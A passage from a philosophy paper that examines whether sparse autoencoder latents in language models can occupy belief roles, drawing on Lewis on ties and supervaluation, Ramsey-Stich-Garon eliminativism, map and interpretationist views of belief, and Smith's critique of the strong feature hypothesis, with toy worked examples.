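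A stronger test would start with a model trained to pursue a known goal. Researchers could then check whether the same latents are active whenever the model pursues that goal, even by unfamiliar means, and inactive when it only reads about the goal.

### Are latents even parts of a belief?

Beliefs and desires could still be made up of latents. Grindrod argues against a related view, that the meaning of a word in a language model is a combination of features. On that view, the meaning of "king" might consist of features such as masculine, royal and leader.

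The simplest argument for the view is that an SAE rebuilds each activation vector by adding up latents, so the latents must be its parts. Grindrod replies with an analogy. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the strips would be identical, and we could rebuild many words from the same strips. But the strips would be parts of the printed words, not of their meanings.

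Grindrod then looks at what latents respond to. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents in one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries are noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one roughly to first-person language and the passage of time, and one to verbs involving the body. The first supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning, while the others mostly reflect how the word fits into the text. He chose this example because it is unusually tidy. A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B included ones for sports injuries, legal citations and a programming keyword, none of which looks like a basic building block of meaning.

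Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. A dictionary with tens of millions of latents has more latents than the language has words, so nothing forces it to learn a small set of basic meanings. Nested dictionaries, which encourage general latents, did not clearly solve this. In the sample Grindrod examined, even the most general group included a latent for a particular technique of running computer code.

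The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised another, older objection. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should be a possible meaning by itself. But whatever distinguishes red from the other colours seems to apply only to things that are already coloured, so the "coloured" part adds nothing. Latents make this even harder because they can be active to different degrees, and it is unclear what "king" would mean with the royal part at half strength. Grindrod leaves this problem open.

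His case against basic parts is convincing, and it fits Leask and colleagues' finding that a latent for Einstein could be broken down further. But the parts of a belief do not have to be basic. Texas can be part of the belief that Dallas is in Texas even if the concept of Texas has parts of its own. The analogy with strips of paper also leaves out causation. Replacing the Texas latents with California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku name a different capital, but a strip of paper has no comparable effect on how anyone uses a word.

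For a functionalist, a latent that is part of a belief must make the same kind of contribution to every belief that involves its concept, but it doesn't need to be a basic unit of meaning. For example, the Texas latents that help the model judge that Dallas is in Texas must also help it judge that Texas borders Mexico. Dictionaries of different sizes might contain different sets of latents that all meet this condition.

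## What if several candidates fill the role equally well?

If several sets of latents can each make the contribution a belief requires, the belief role may have more than one occupant in the same model. Lewis's method of defining mental terms requires exactly one occupant. He returned to this requirement several times between 1970 and 1994, and eventually changed his mind about what happens when it isn't met.

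### Lewis on uniqueness, near misses and ties

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) is about scientific theories that introduce new words. Replacing these words with variables, as in a Ramsey sentence, gives a condition, $T[x]$. Lewis calls a list of things that meets this condition a realization of the theory.

If there is exactly one realization, the new words name the things on that list. If there is none, they name nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The difficult case is a theory with several realizations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's approach implied that the words then name the things on one of the lists, without settling which. Lewis objected that any choice between the lists would be arbitrary. He preferred to say that the words name nothing and that the theory is false. On his definition, the words name something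 only if

$$\exists y\,\forall x\,\big(T[x]\leftrightarrow x=y\big),$$

which means that there is one list $y$ such that a list meets the condition if, and only if, it is $y$.

Different things can still fill the same role in different systems. Pain might be one state in humans and another in Martians, and Lewis could speak of human pain and Martian pain. In a tie, by contrast, the competing states are all in the same system at the same time. Lewis thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid ties. One of his examples was a theory that describes a machine only by how its states lead from inputs to outputs and to one another. He expected that a complete account of the machine's internal structure would show that exactly one set of internal states fits the theory.

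In his 1972 paper, Lewis applied the same rule to the detective's story about X, Y and Z. If the story is true both of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of Green, White and Scarlet, then X, Y and Z name nobody, because "there is no such thing as the occupant of a doubly occupied role". He compared "X" to "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons.

Lewis thought the same would happen if the second trio were Green, Peacock and Scarlet. This seems harsh, because "Y" would name nobody even though Peacock is Y in both trios. Mental terms would have the same problem, because Lewis defines them together. If two states filled the role of the museum belief equally well, the term for the desire to visit the museum would name nothing either, even if only one state could be that desire.

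If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, the story is true of nobody. The names still refer to the trio that comes closest to fitting it, provided that trio comes close enough and no other comes equally close.

In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis was more relaxed about both problems. He wrote that "imperfect deservers of the name may yet deserve it well enough", and accepted that nobody has decided exactly how well is well enough. He also gave up the view that a name refers to nothing when two things fill its role. He thought it might be better to say, at least sometimes, that the name is ambiguous in what it refers to, and he leaned the same way on "the moon of Mars".

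A test from Lewis's 1970 paper supports this change. He suggested that we find out whether a theory's words require a unique realization by asking what people would say if they learned that there were several. Suppose neuroscientists found that two overlapping patterns in your brain fitted the role of one of your beliefs equally well. Few people would conclude that you didn't have the belief, and even fewer would conclude that you had no desires either.

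### Four candidates for the museum belief

To see what a tie would look like, imagine a small model that advises tourists, with an activation vector of three numbers. Once it has read that the museum closes on Mondays, the vector is

$$h_{\text{plan}}=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$$

while it plans a trip, and

$$h_{\text{question}}=(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$$

while it answers a question about opening hours. If it has read nothing about the closing day, all three numbers are zero. Later layers use only the first number. If it is above 0.4, the model plans the museum visit for Tuesday instead of Monday, and answers "no" when someone asks whether the museum is open on Mondays. (Assume that the desire to visit is stored elsewhere and stays the same.)

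A large dictionary has two fine latents, one for each of these directions. A small dictionary has one broad latent, whose direction is the average of the two, $(0.8,0.3,0.3)$, scaled to length 1. A latent is active if the inner product of the vector with its direction is above 0.7. It then adds its direction, multiplied by that inner product, to the reconstruction.

There are four candidates for the occupant of the belief role:

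- the broad latent;
- the planning latent, which is one of the two fine latents;
- the group of both fine latents, which counts as present when either is active;
- the vector's position in the plane that the two fine directions span.

The toy definition of the museum belief has three tests: whether reading about the closing day produces the candidate, whether removing the candidate changes the plan, and whether removing it changes the answer.

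The broad latent's inner product with the planning vector is about 0.91, so it contributes $(0.8,0.3,0.3)$. Removing this contribution leaves $(0,0.3,-0.3)$. The first number is zero, so the model plans the visit for Monday. Likewise, when the broad latent's contribution is removed from the question vector, the model no longer answers "no".

The planning latent accounts for the whole planning vector, so removing it also changes the plan. But its inner product with the question vector is only 0.64, so it is inactive there and removing it doesn't change the answer. The group always has one active member, which accounts for the whole vector. The position in the plane also accounts for the whole vector.

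| Candidate | Reading about the closing day produces it | Removing it changes the plan | Removing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning latent | Only when planning | Yes | No |
| Group of fine latents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the plane | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three candidates pass every test, even though we know every number in this system and exactly what later layers do with it. Lewis hoped that a complete account of a machine would leave only one realization. That looks too optimistic, unless some of these candidates turn out to be the same state.

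The planning latent does worse only because the role includes a clause about answers. Papineau (1996) says in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that the main puzzle about definitions of this kind is that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong in them. Few people would drop the clause about answers, since telling others what you believe is a central part of believing it. But including or omitting a more marginal clause could change which latent fits the role best.

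### Which candidates really compete

The planning latent is part of the group, but the two fine latents may still look like rivals, since one fills the role in plans and the other in answers. Lewis discusses a similar case, in which two mechanical calculators have the same design and each has a switch that selects which of two registers stores the amount it carries. He recommends saying that in both calculators, the role of carrying seventeen belongs to the state of whichever register the switch selects, rather than saying that different states play the role when one calculator uses register A and the other register B. In the same way, the belief role could belong to whichever fine latent the type of text selects.

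Lewis wouldn't accept every combination of this kind. He says it would be absurd to claim that some meat cooked because it was "either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora". The group of fine latents is more acceptable because both members contribute 0.8 to the number that later layers use. If plans depended on the second number and answers on the third, the group would have no such common factor and would be more like Lewis's meat example.

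The broad latent and the position in the plane are the same state under two descriptions. One coordinate of the position is its distance along the average direction, and the other is how far it leans towards planning or towards questions. The lean makes no difference to the first number, so by Yablo's standard of proportionality we should leave it out. That leaves the distance along the average direction, which determines whether the broad latent is active. This result depends on the two fine latents contributing equally to the first number. If they didn't, a different direction in the plane would matter, and the broad latent and the position could be rivals.

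The broad latent and the group are true rivals because one can fill the role when the other does not. Suppose the model's vector is $(0.8,0,0)$ when it writes a letter to a friend. The first number is still 0.8, so the model still avoids Monday. The broad latent is active, with an inner product of 0.71, and removing it lowers the first number to about 0.18, which is enough to change the plan. But both fine latents have inner products of 0.64, so neither is active, and only the broad latent fills the role for letters.

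Someone who favours the group could add a third fine latent for letters, if the dictionary has one, or reply that letters are rare. In 1994, Lewis defined a mental state as the one that *typically* occupies its role, and the group might still meet that definition. But whether it does depends on which texts we count. *Of Mice and Madmen*, a draft paper on Lewis's functionalism, argues that his reliance on what is typical creates its own indeterminacy problem when the population is very large. The range of texts a language model might process is also large.

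### What "the belief" could name in a tie

If we consider only the model's plans and its answers to questions, the broad latent and the group still fill the role equally well. On Lewis's original view, "the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays" then names nothing, so the model has no such belief, even though it plans around the closing day and gives the right answer when asked.

That rule would eliminate much more than beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* describes a puzzle about clouds. A cloud has no sharp edges, so many slightly different collections of water droplets are equally good candidates for being that cloud. If a tie meant that none of them was a cloud, there would be no clouds and, by similar reasoning, no people. The philosopher Peter Unger accepted this conclusion, but most philosophers treat it as a reason to reject the argument.

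Partial denotation is a less drastic response, and the one that influenced Lewis's change of mind. Hartry Field proposed it in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). His example, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is the Newtonian physicists' word "mass". Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed. In Field's view, no fact makes the Newtonians' word refer to one rather than the other, so it partially refers to both. Similarly, "the belief" could partially denote both the broad latent and the group.

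Neither rest mass nor relativistic mass behaves exactly as Newtonians thought mass did, whereas the broad latent and the group both meet every clause of the museum role. But partial denotation suits both cases, and it explains how a word can be useful and informative without having a single referent.

If several features fill the role equally well, we need a rule for deciding which sentences about the belief are true. Lewis offers one in *Many, but Almost One* (1993). In his example, a cat called Tibbles is alone on a mat, shedding. A thousand of its hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still part of the cat. There are therefore at least 1,001 candidates for being Tibbles, one that includes all the loose hairs and a thousand that each leave out one of them. Lewis says nobody has ever decided exactly which of these the word "cat" applies to, and nobody needs to.

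He uses supervaluation, a method he takes from Bas van Fraassen. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the missing decision, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. For example, if you say that a famous architect designed Fred's house, you may never have thought about whether the house includes the attached garage. If the architect designed both, what you said is true either way. "There is one cat on the mat" is also true, because each way of deciding picks out exactly one candidate.

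Here is the same method applied to the museum belief, for a text in which the model is planning a trip.

| Sentence | If "the belief" names the broad latent | If "the belief" names the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model believes that the museum is closed on Mondays | True | True | True |
| The belief led the model to choose Tuesday | True | True | True |
| Exactly one of the candidates is the belief | True | True | True |
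| The broad latent is the belief | True | False | Neither |
| The group of fine latents is the belief | False | True | Neither |
| The planning latent alone is the belief | False | False | False |

So the model can definitely have the belief without any latent or group of latents definitely being the belief. It also makes sense to keep looking for what fills the role, because a search can rule out candidates, such as the planning latent. And we can still call the other state the desire to visit the museum, because it is that desire whichever candidate we choose as the belief.

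Exactly one candidate is the belief, but we can't truly say of any particular candidate that it is the belief. Lewis admits that this is peculiar, and compares it to owing someone a horse when there is no particular horse that you owe.

He also notes that the method can seem artificial when the candidates are very different. If you say you are going to the bank, you presumably mean either a riverbank or a financial institution, and it would be strange to defend the statement because it is true of both. The broad latent and the group are much more alike than that. When the model is planning, one contributes $(0.8,0.3,0.3)$ and the other $(0.8,0.6,0)$. They differ more than the candidate cats, which differ by only a few hairs, but the comparison with Fred's house and garage seems fair.

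A more serious limitation is that supervaluation settles whether the model has the belief only when the candidates are all present or all absent. In the letter, the broad latent is active and the group is not. If both are still acceptable candidates, "the model believes that the museum is closed on Mondays" is neither true nor false there, even though the model still avoids Monday. The sensible response is to exclude the group, since it fails to account for what the model does. But then we have to decide which candidates are acceptable before we can apply the method. Lewis concedes that the range of acceptable interpretations depends on context and is somewhat indeterminate.

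Naturalness might break the tie. Lewis thought some things are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the more natural candidate unless our usage rules it out. He used this idea to explain why "plus" means addition and not some bizarre function that agrees with addition only for small numbers. However, he thought it was no help with Tibbles, because no candidate is a more natural object than the rest. Being a single item doesn't make the broad latent more natural than the group, because it is a single item only in the small dictionary. In the large one, the two fine latents are the single items, and the broad latent's direction is a mixture of them.

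We could also say that both candidates are the belief but count them as one. Lewis suggests this as a second solution for the cats, because they overlap so much that they are almost identical. It works less well for Fred's house, which is noticeably different with and without its garage. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two proposals that might work better. Dan López de Sa, who discusses Lewis's two solutions in *Lewis vs Lewis on the Problem of the Many* (2014), suggests that we ordinarily count only things that have no parts in common, so Fred has one house. C. S. Sutton suggests that we count overlapping things separately if they have very different functions. Sutton's proposal fits functionalism well because the broad latent and the group have the same function in plans and answers, so they would count as one belief.

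### If the belief is having the role filled

A tie hardly matters to role functionalists, who identify the belief with the property of having some state that fills the role, not with the state itself. On their view, the model believes that the museum is closed on Mondays if at least one state fills the role. The letter causes no difficulty either, because the broad latent fills the role there whether or not the group does.

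The difficulty is explaining how beliefs cause anything. Lewis agrees that the property exists, but he denies that it occupies the role, because it covers too many different kinds of states. Humans, Martians and language models could all have it for different reasons. He thinks the state that fills the role does the causing, and that adding the property as another cause would count the same cause twice. He considers it absurd to say that a belief itself has no effects. But he calls the role functionalists' mistake superficial, because they pick out the right properties and only name them differently.

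Role functionalists can reply that when we say the model chose Tuesday because it believed the museum was closed on Monday, we mean that some state with the right role led to the choice. This makes the sentence true, but the belief then explains the choice without causing it. There is also still a tie over which state did cause it. Both the broad latent and the group pass the removal test, and each accounts for the full 0.8 in the first number. They can't be separate causes whose contributions add up, because the total would be 1.6. Supervaluation can help here too, since whichever candidate we pick, it is true that exactly one of the two caused the plan. But then role functionalists need the same method for causes that filler functionalists need for beliefs.

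## Must each belief have an internal part of its own?

Candidates can tie for a belief's role only if the belief is supposed to have an internal state of its own. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that people ordinarily suppose this. They concluded that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs.

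### Seventeen sentences in a small network

Their first premise, which they call propositional modularity, is that people treat beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs, so either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. We assume that there is usually a fact about which belief Clouseau used, or whether he used both.

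The second premise concerns networks. Ramsey and colleagues trained one with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 sentences as true (such as "Dogs have fur") or false (such as "Fish have fleas"). They coded each sentence as a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. After training, the network gave an output above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was in the training set.

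Everything this network learned is in its 68 connection weights and five offsets. Each answer depends on many of these numbers, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular sentence played a causal role in an answer.

They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a memory with a separate entry for each fact, this would add one entry. But the two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be singled out as the belief that fish have eggs. Countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues think these networks would have nothing in common that we could describe in terms of units and weights. In that case, the people who believe that dogs have fur would not form a real psychological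 kind.

They did not claim that human memory works this way. Their thesis is conditional, and they noted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use the thesis as an argument against such models.

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Bogdan (2015) denies that common-sense psychology is committed to any definite design of the mind. He regards it as a practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people rather than a primitive scientific theory. Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the final step. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary picture of tables, but that doesn't mean there are no tables.

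Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no general rule for deciding whether a new theory shows that something doesn't exist or only corrects our view of it, and they call this a judgment call. However, they resist keeping every old word, because someone who did so could equally say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Lewis later held that something that fills a role imperfectly can deserve the name well enough, which is a sensible middle position. On this view, separateness is one of many platitudes about beliefs, and beliefs could exist even if it were false.

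### Shared weights can hold separate facts

The fact that every weight changes when a network learns something does not show that the network's facts are inseparable. Take a toy memory with two weights, $w=(2,1)$. It codes "dogs have fur" as $a=(1,1)$ and "fish have scales" as $b=(1,-1)$, and it accepts a sentence if the inner product of $w$ with its code is above 0.5. The scores are 3 and 1, so it accepts both. We can write the weights as

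$$w=1.5\,a+0.5\,b.$$

To remove only the fact that fish have scales from the memory, we subtract $0.5\,b$, which leaves $(1.5,1.5)$. Both weights have changed, but the score for dogs is still 3, and the score for fish is now 0. Before the change, $0.5\,b$ also contributed nothing to the score for dogs, because $a$ and $b$ are at right angles. So each fact is spread over both weights, yet one can be active while the other is not, as propositional modularity requires.

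In the network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight 1s, so removing one fact by simple subtraction would disturb the other. This overlap probably also helped the network judge new sentences about cats. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a model to show that distributed representations can have separate effects. Ramsey replied that the parts of their model with separate effects were not truly distributed. The toy memory avoids that objection, but only because its codes don't overlap.

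Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a hidden, separable code would seriously undermine their argument, and said it was up to critics to show that one was likely. SAEs provide some evidence for such a code, because some of the latents they find have separate effects, as the Texas latents did in the Dallas experiment. Lindsey and colleagues could even ask which route the model took to its answer, as we do with Clouseau. They found that it reached "Austin" both through Texas and straight from Dallas.

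The changes in a dictionary as it grows do not undo this result. Two dictionaries may divide the Texas information differently, but if both can separate it from the California information, both count against the claim that nothing in the network is separable. Splitting does threaten the stronger idea that there is one correct list of separate beliefs, but common sense may not be committed to that idea. If Henry forgets that the keys are in the refrigerator, few people would think we must decide whether he also lost a second belief, that they are in the kitchen, before we can say what he forgot.

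SAEs leave two larger gaps in the reply. First, the Texas latents represent a concept, but Ramsey and colleagues asked about whole propositions. Second, latents are active only briefly. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about other things, so Ramsey and colleagues deny that a pattern of activation could be that belief. They considered identifying the belief with a network's standing tendency to produce the pattern, but objected that these tendencies are not separable in a distributed network. To answer that objection, researchers would have to find separable parts in the weights of a large model, and methods for decomposing weights have so far worked only on small networks.

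### Clusters of activation vectors

The philosopher Andy Clark answered the argument by moving to a higher level of description. If we record a network's activation vectors for many inputs, they often fall into groups, and these groups can be meaningful even when no single unit or weight is. Clark still accepted that networks store information in an overlapping way. According to *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of his book, this was one of the features he most admired in them.

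A well-known case is NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn written letters into speech sounds. Its designers paired each activation vector with its nearest neighbour, then joined the pairs into larger and larger groups to form a tree. The broadest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants, although nobody had trained the network to make that distinction.

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, proposes a general account on which the items in a network that have content are clusters of this kind. He starts from the fact that trained networks often classify new examples correctly. If a new example falls into an existing cluster because it shares a relevant property with the old examples, we can explain the success by saying that the cluster represents that property. The cluster misrepresents an example that falls into it without having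 the property.

Clusters help answer the objection that networks with the same information have nothing in common. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared networks that had learned to sort 627 colour samples into five colours. The networks had different weights and up to ten hidden units. Those with at least three hidden units arranged the samples in much the same way, so samples close together in one network were close together in the others.

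An activation vector belongs to only one cluster at a given level of the tree, but it can activate a hundred latents. If ten properties can each be present or absent independently, ten latents can describe every case, whereas clustering would need $2^{10}=1{,}024$ clusters. Clustering suits NETtalk, which handles one sound at a time, better than a language model, whose activation vectors represent many things at once. At the limit of splitting, where each vector activates at most one latent, an SAE in effect sorts vectors into clusters by their direction.

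Clusters have their own version of feature splitting, because someone has to decide where to cut the tree, and a lower cut in NETtalk's tree gives narrower groups of sounds. It also isn't settled that clusters are the right unit. Townsend (2023) compares them with two alternatives: polytopes, which are regions where a network's response follows a single linear rule, and the structural resemblance between a network's states and what they represent. So using clusters helps to show that a distributed network can have meaningful states, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide them.

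### Belief as a map

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis takes up Frank Ramsey's comparison of belief to a map we steer by, and suggests that if the comparison is right, "beliefs" is a bogus plural. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson develop the idea in their textbook *Philosophy of Mind and Cognition* (1996). A city map may show that the museum is north of the station, but no single patch of ink represents that fact by itself. Moving the museum on the map also changes its distance from the park, the river and everything else. Each part of a map contributes to what the whole represents, but there is no natural way to divide the map into smallest pieces that are each true or false.

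If belief is map-like in this way, it is a mistake to ask which latent is the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays. A dictionary would be more like the index of a street atlas, which can be longer or shorter without any change to the city. Feature splitting would then cast no doubt on the existence or content of belief, but it would cast doubt on whether a map-like state can be read one item at a time, because the index leaves out how the places are arranged.

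Clouseau's case is harder for this view to explain. A defender can say that a belief caused an action if the action would not have happened had the map been different in that respect. But Clouseau would have inferred that the butler was lying even without his belief about the hotel, because he could have relied on his belief about the train, and vice versa. The defender could reply that Clouseau consulted only one region of his map. That is reasonable, but the defender must then once again find parts with separate effects, even if those parts are not beliefs.

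In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use maps to explain structural theories of representation, on which an internal state represents things by mirroring how they are related. They cite a test in which GPT-3 saw small grids of 0s with a single 1 and had to name the 1's direction. After examples that used only northern and eastern directions, it could also name southern and western ones. It also succeeded on rotated grids, so it seems to have learned how the directions are related rather than just four separate labels. This supports a map-like structure for only one small subject, whereas Lewis's claim covers belief as a whole.

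There is also evidence against a single map in the weights. A map that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome also shows Rome as having the Eiffel Tower. But the edited GPT-J, which placed the tower in Rome, did not link Rome back to the tower. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a similar problem, the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Lewis allowed elsewhere that a person's beliefs can divide into fragments that disagree. A language model may likewise have many partial maps, but if the fragments become small enough, this view is hard to distinguish from the view that beliefs are separate.

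### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Dennett's version of interpretationism doesn't require any particular internal structure. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he asks what makes a pattern real, using an image of 900 dots that form alternating black and white bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If only a few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. By the formula for $H(p)$ given earlier, the exceptions take about 73 bits if each dot has a 1% chance of being wrong, 422 bits at 10% and 730 bits at 25%. At 50%, they take all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has noticed it.

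Beliefs are real in the same way. We can predict much of people's behaviour from a short description by attributing beliefs and desires to them, though with some errors. Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Dennett thinks that both patterns can be real, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

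Choosing between dictionaries of different sizes is similar, since a smaller one is simpler but leaves more error. If both describe the activation vectors in fewer bits than a full list would take, both capture real patterns in them. But this test is easy to pass, since SAEs find easily described latents even in networks with random weights. For Dennett, the patterns that matter for belief are in the system's behaviour, so feature splitting gives him no reason to doubt that a model has beliefs. He would worry more about behaviour too erratic for any short description.

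Goldstein and Levinstein's main concern about applying interpretationism to language models is that a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to attribute one stable set of beliefs and desires to the model. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a separate agent, or the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Coding agents, which plan, write and test software over many steps, give an interpretationist better evidence, because their behaviour fits beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's request. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open, partly because the goals come from the user's instructions.

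A common objection is that behaviour isn't enough for belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss Ned Block's imagined machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge database. Its behaviour could contain all the patterns of a person's, but most people would deny that it believes what it prints. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such machines, because they produce new text and can memorise only so much. So the objection gives us a reason to look inside a model, but not to expect a separate item for each belief.

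Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question of belief to be easier to settle on theories that require internal representations, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals. They also think SAEs help with a known weakness of probes, which is that they may pick up information the model doesn't use, because SAEs find features without anyone choosing the property in advance. I think this is too optimistic. An SAE can also find structure that the model never uses, and even in the toy tourist adviser, where we had every number, several candidates remained. Having the numbers helps a lot in testing a proposed state, but it isn't enough to determine how to divide them into states.

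### Belief relative to a question

Seth Yalcin's *Belief as Question-Sensitive* (2018) makes the level of detail part of belief itself. On this view, a person believes something relative to a question, which divides the possibilities into cells, one for each complete answer. Write $Q$ for the question and $B_Q$ for the cells that the person has not ruled out. The person believes $p$ relative to $Q$ if

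1. $p$ is a combination of one or more cells of $Q$, so that the question is fine enough to express it; and
2. every cell in $B_Q$ is part of $p$.

Suppose the question of whether the museum is open on Mondays has two cells, open and closed. A tourist who has ruled out "open" believes the museum is closed. Relative to this question, she has no view about whether it closes for cleaning, because no combination of cells expresses that. A finer question has three cells: open, closed for cleaning, and closed for another reason. If she has ruled out only "open", she still believes the museum is closed, since the two remaining cells together make up "closed". If she has also ruled out "closed for another reason", she believes it is closed for cleaning.

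One motive for such views is an example from Robert Stalnaker. King William III believed that England could avoid a war with France. In every possibility where England avoids a war, it also avoids a nuclear war, but it would be odd to say that William believed England could avoid a nuclear war, since none of his questions distinguished nuclear wars from others.

Feature splitting seems much less of a problem on this account. If a large dictionary has separate latents for closed museums, closed shops and closed offices, the judgment that a building is closed can correspond to all three together, just as a belief can cover several cells. Absorption is no worse, because one latent for a famous museum's closing and another for all other closings still cover every case between them. Even a continuous shape fits, because nearby positions on it can correspond to the same answer to a question. For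 example, 10 and 11 characters so far may count as the same if all that matters is whether the next word fits on the line.

However, we can't determine from a dictionary which question to use, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size, whereas Yalcin's question depends on the believer's state. To find a model's questions, we would have to see which differences affect what it does. In the base64 example, the model's prediction depended on whether the last token was a digit, so it is reasonable to attribute to the model a question that separates digits from letters. But if a dictionary separated closures for cleaning from other closures, and nothing the model does ever depended on that difference, the finer question would belong to the researcher and not to the model.

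## Is occupancy relative to the method of description?

Researchers found each candidate for a belief in a model, from the Texas latents to positions on a curve, by using a method of description they chose. Two theses about how much depends on that choice are easy to confuse.

The weak thesis is that descriptions at different levels of detail can all be correct about the same underlying facts. A street map that shows a museum's two entrances and a national map that shows the whole city as a dot can both be accurate, and someone with all the street maps could draw the national one. Similarly, one dictionary's latent for closed buildings and another's latents for closed museums, shops and offices could all correctly describe the same state of the model.

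The strong thesis is that nothing occupies the belief role until someone chooses a method of description. The stars in the constellation Cassiopeia are real, but they lie at very different distances from Earth and form a group only because people decided to group them. If latents are like constellations, it makes no sense to ask which state occupies the belief role without saying which dictionary we are using.

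Needing some method to find a candidate doesn't imply the strong thesis. We need microscopes to see bacteria, but bacteria would exist without them. The thesis would have better support if nothing relevant to the belief role stayed the same when the method changed.

The weak thesis has a more exact form in the theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a way to tell when a high-level causal model is a simplification of a more detailed one. In the toy tourist adviser, the detailed model has three numbers, and later layers respond only to whether the first is above 0.4. A simpler model of the same system is also correct. It has one variable, "closed on Mondays" or "not closed on Mondays", which determines the plan. Lowering the first number from 0.8 to 0.2 changes the plan exactly as switching the variable does in the simpler model.

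### Smith's case against a complete catalogue

If a model had one correct list of features, a good enough method would find it, and the choice of method would hardly matter. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against this idea in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith suspected that few researchers would defend it outright but that many research plans rely on it. It combines two assumptions:

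1. Everything the model represents is a direction in the space of activation vectors. (There is good evidence for the weaker claim that many things are.)
2. Each direction stands for one thing that a person can understand in isolation.

Together, these two claims imply that a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. But the first could be true without the second. For example, a model might have a direction that works like a loop counter in a program. It would have a clear role in the computation, but we couldn't work out that role from the texts on which the direction is active.

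Smith challenges the second assumption by arguing that there may be no simple concepts for a catalogue to list. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. A bigger catalogue could also be more precise without giving us more understanding. Smith compares such a catalogue to a Jorge Luis Borges character who has a perfect memory but cannot generalise, and who gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale".

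A direction may not have a fixed meaning. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But many of these latents seemed to represent something more specific, judging by the texts that activated them most strongly. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which may differ from one computation to another.

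The argument against the first assumption comes from Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player might picture the board, but choosing a move on the pictured board is much the same problem. If every choice required a further explicit representation, she would never move. At some point she must simply be disposed to respond in the right way. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a very deep search favoured it, and perhaps no part of the program represents that reason.

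If some of a language model's beliefs are tacit in this way, only the whole system fills their roles, and no dictionary of any size will contain a latent for them. This doesn't support the strong thesis, though, because how a network uses a latent is a fact about the network.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a model that doesn't use directions from one whose directions nobody can interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that didn't fit the single-direction picture would be evidence against it, and gave research on circular features as an example. Another reader offered a reason to expect directions: if a layer has to make a decision, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the options. Smith agreed that there are theoretical arguments for directions but thought the question was ultimately empirical.

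A third reader compared the choice of description to one that physicists make for some semiconductors, where they describe the current as the movement of "holes", or places where an electron is missing, instead of following all the electrons. Smith preferred comparisons with the philosophy of mind, because the problem is how an internal state comes to represent a concept. That is reasonable for questions about content, but the physics comparison suits the question of which state fills a causal role. It favours the weak thesis, since physicists can correctly describe the same current in terms of either holes or electrons.

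### What should survive a new dictionary

One way to tell facts from artefacts of a description is to change the description and see what stays true. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees. The first is hotter on both scales, but it is "twice as hot" only in Celsius. Likewise, if a candidate for a belief is real, some facts about it should stay true when the dictionary changes.

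| Property | Should it stay the same? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
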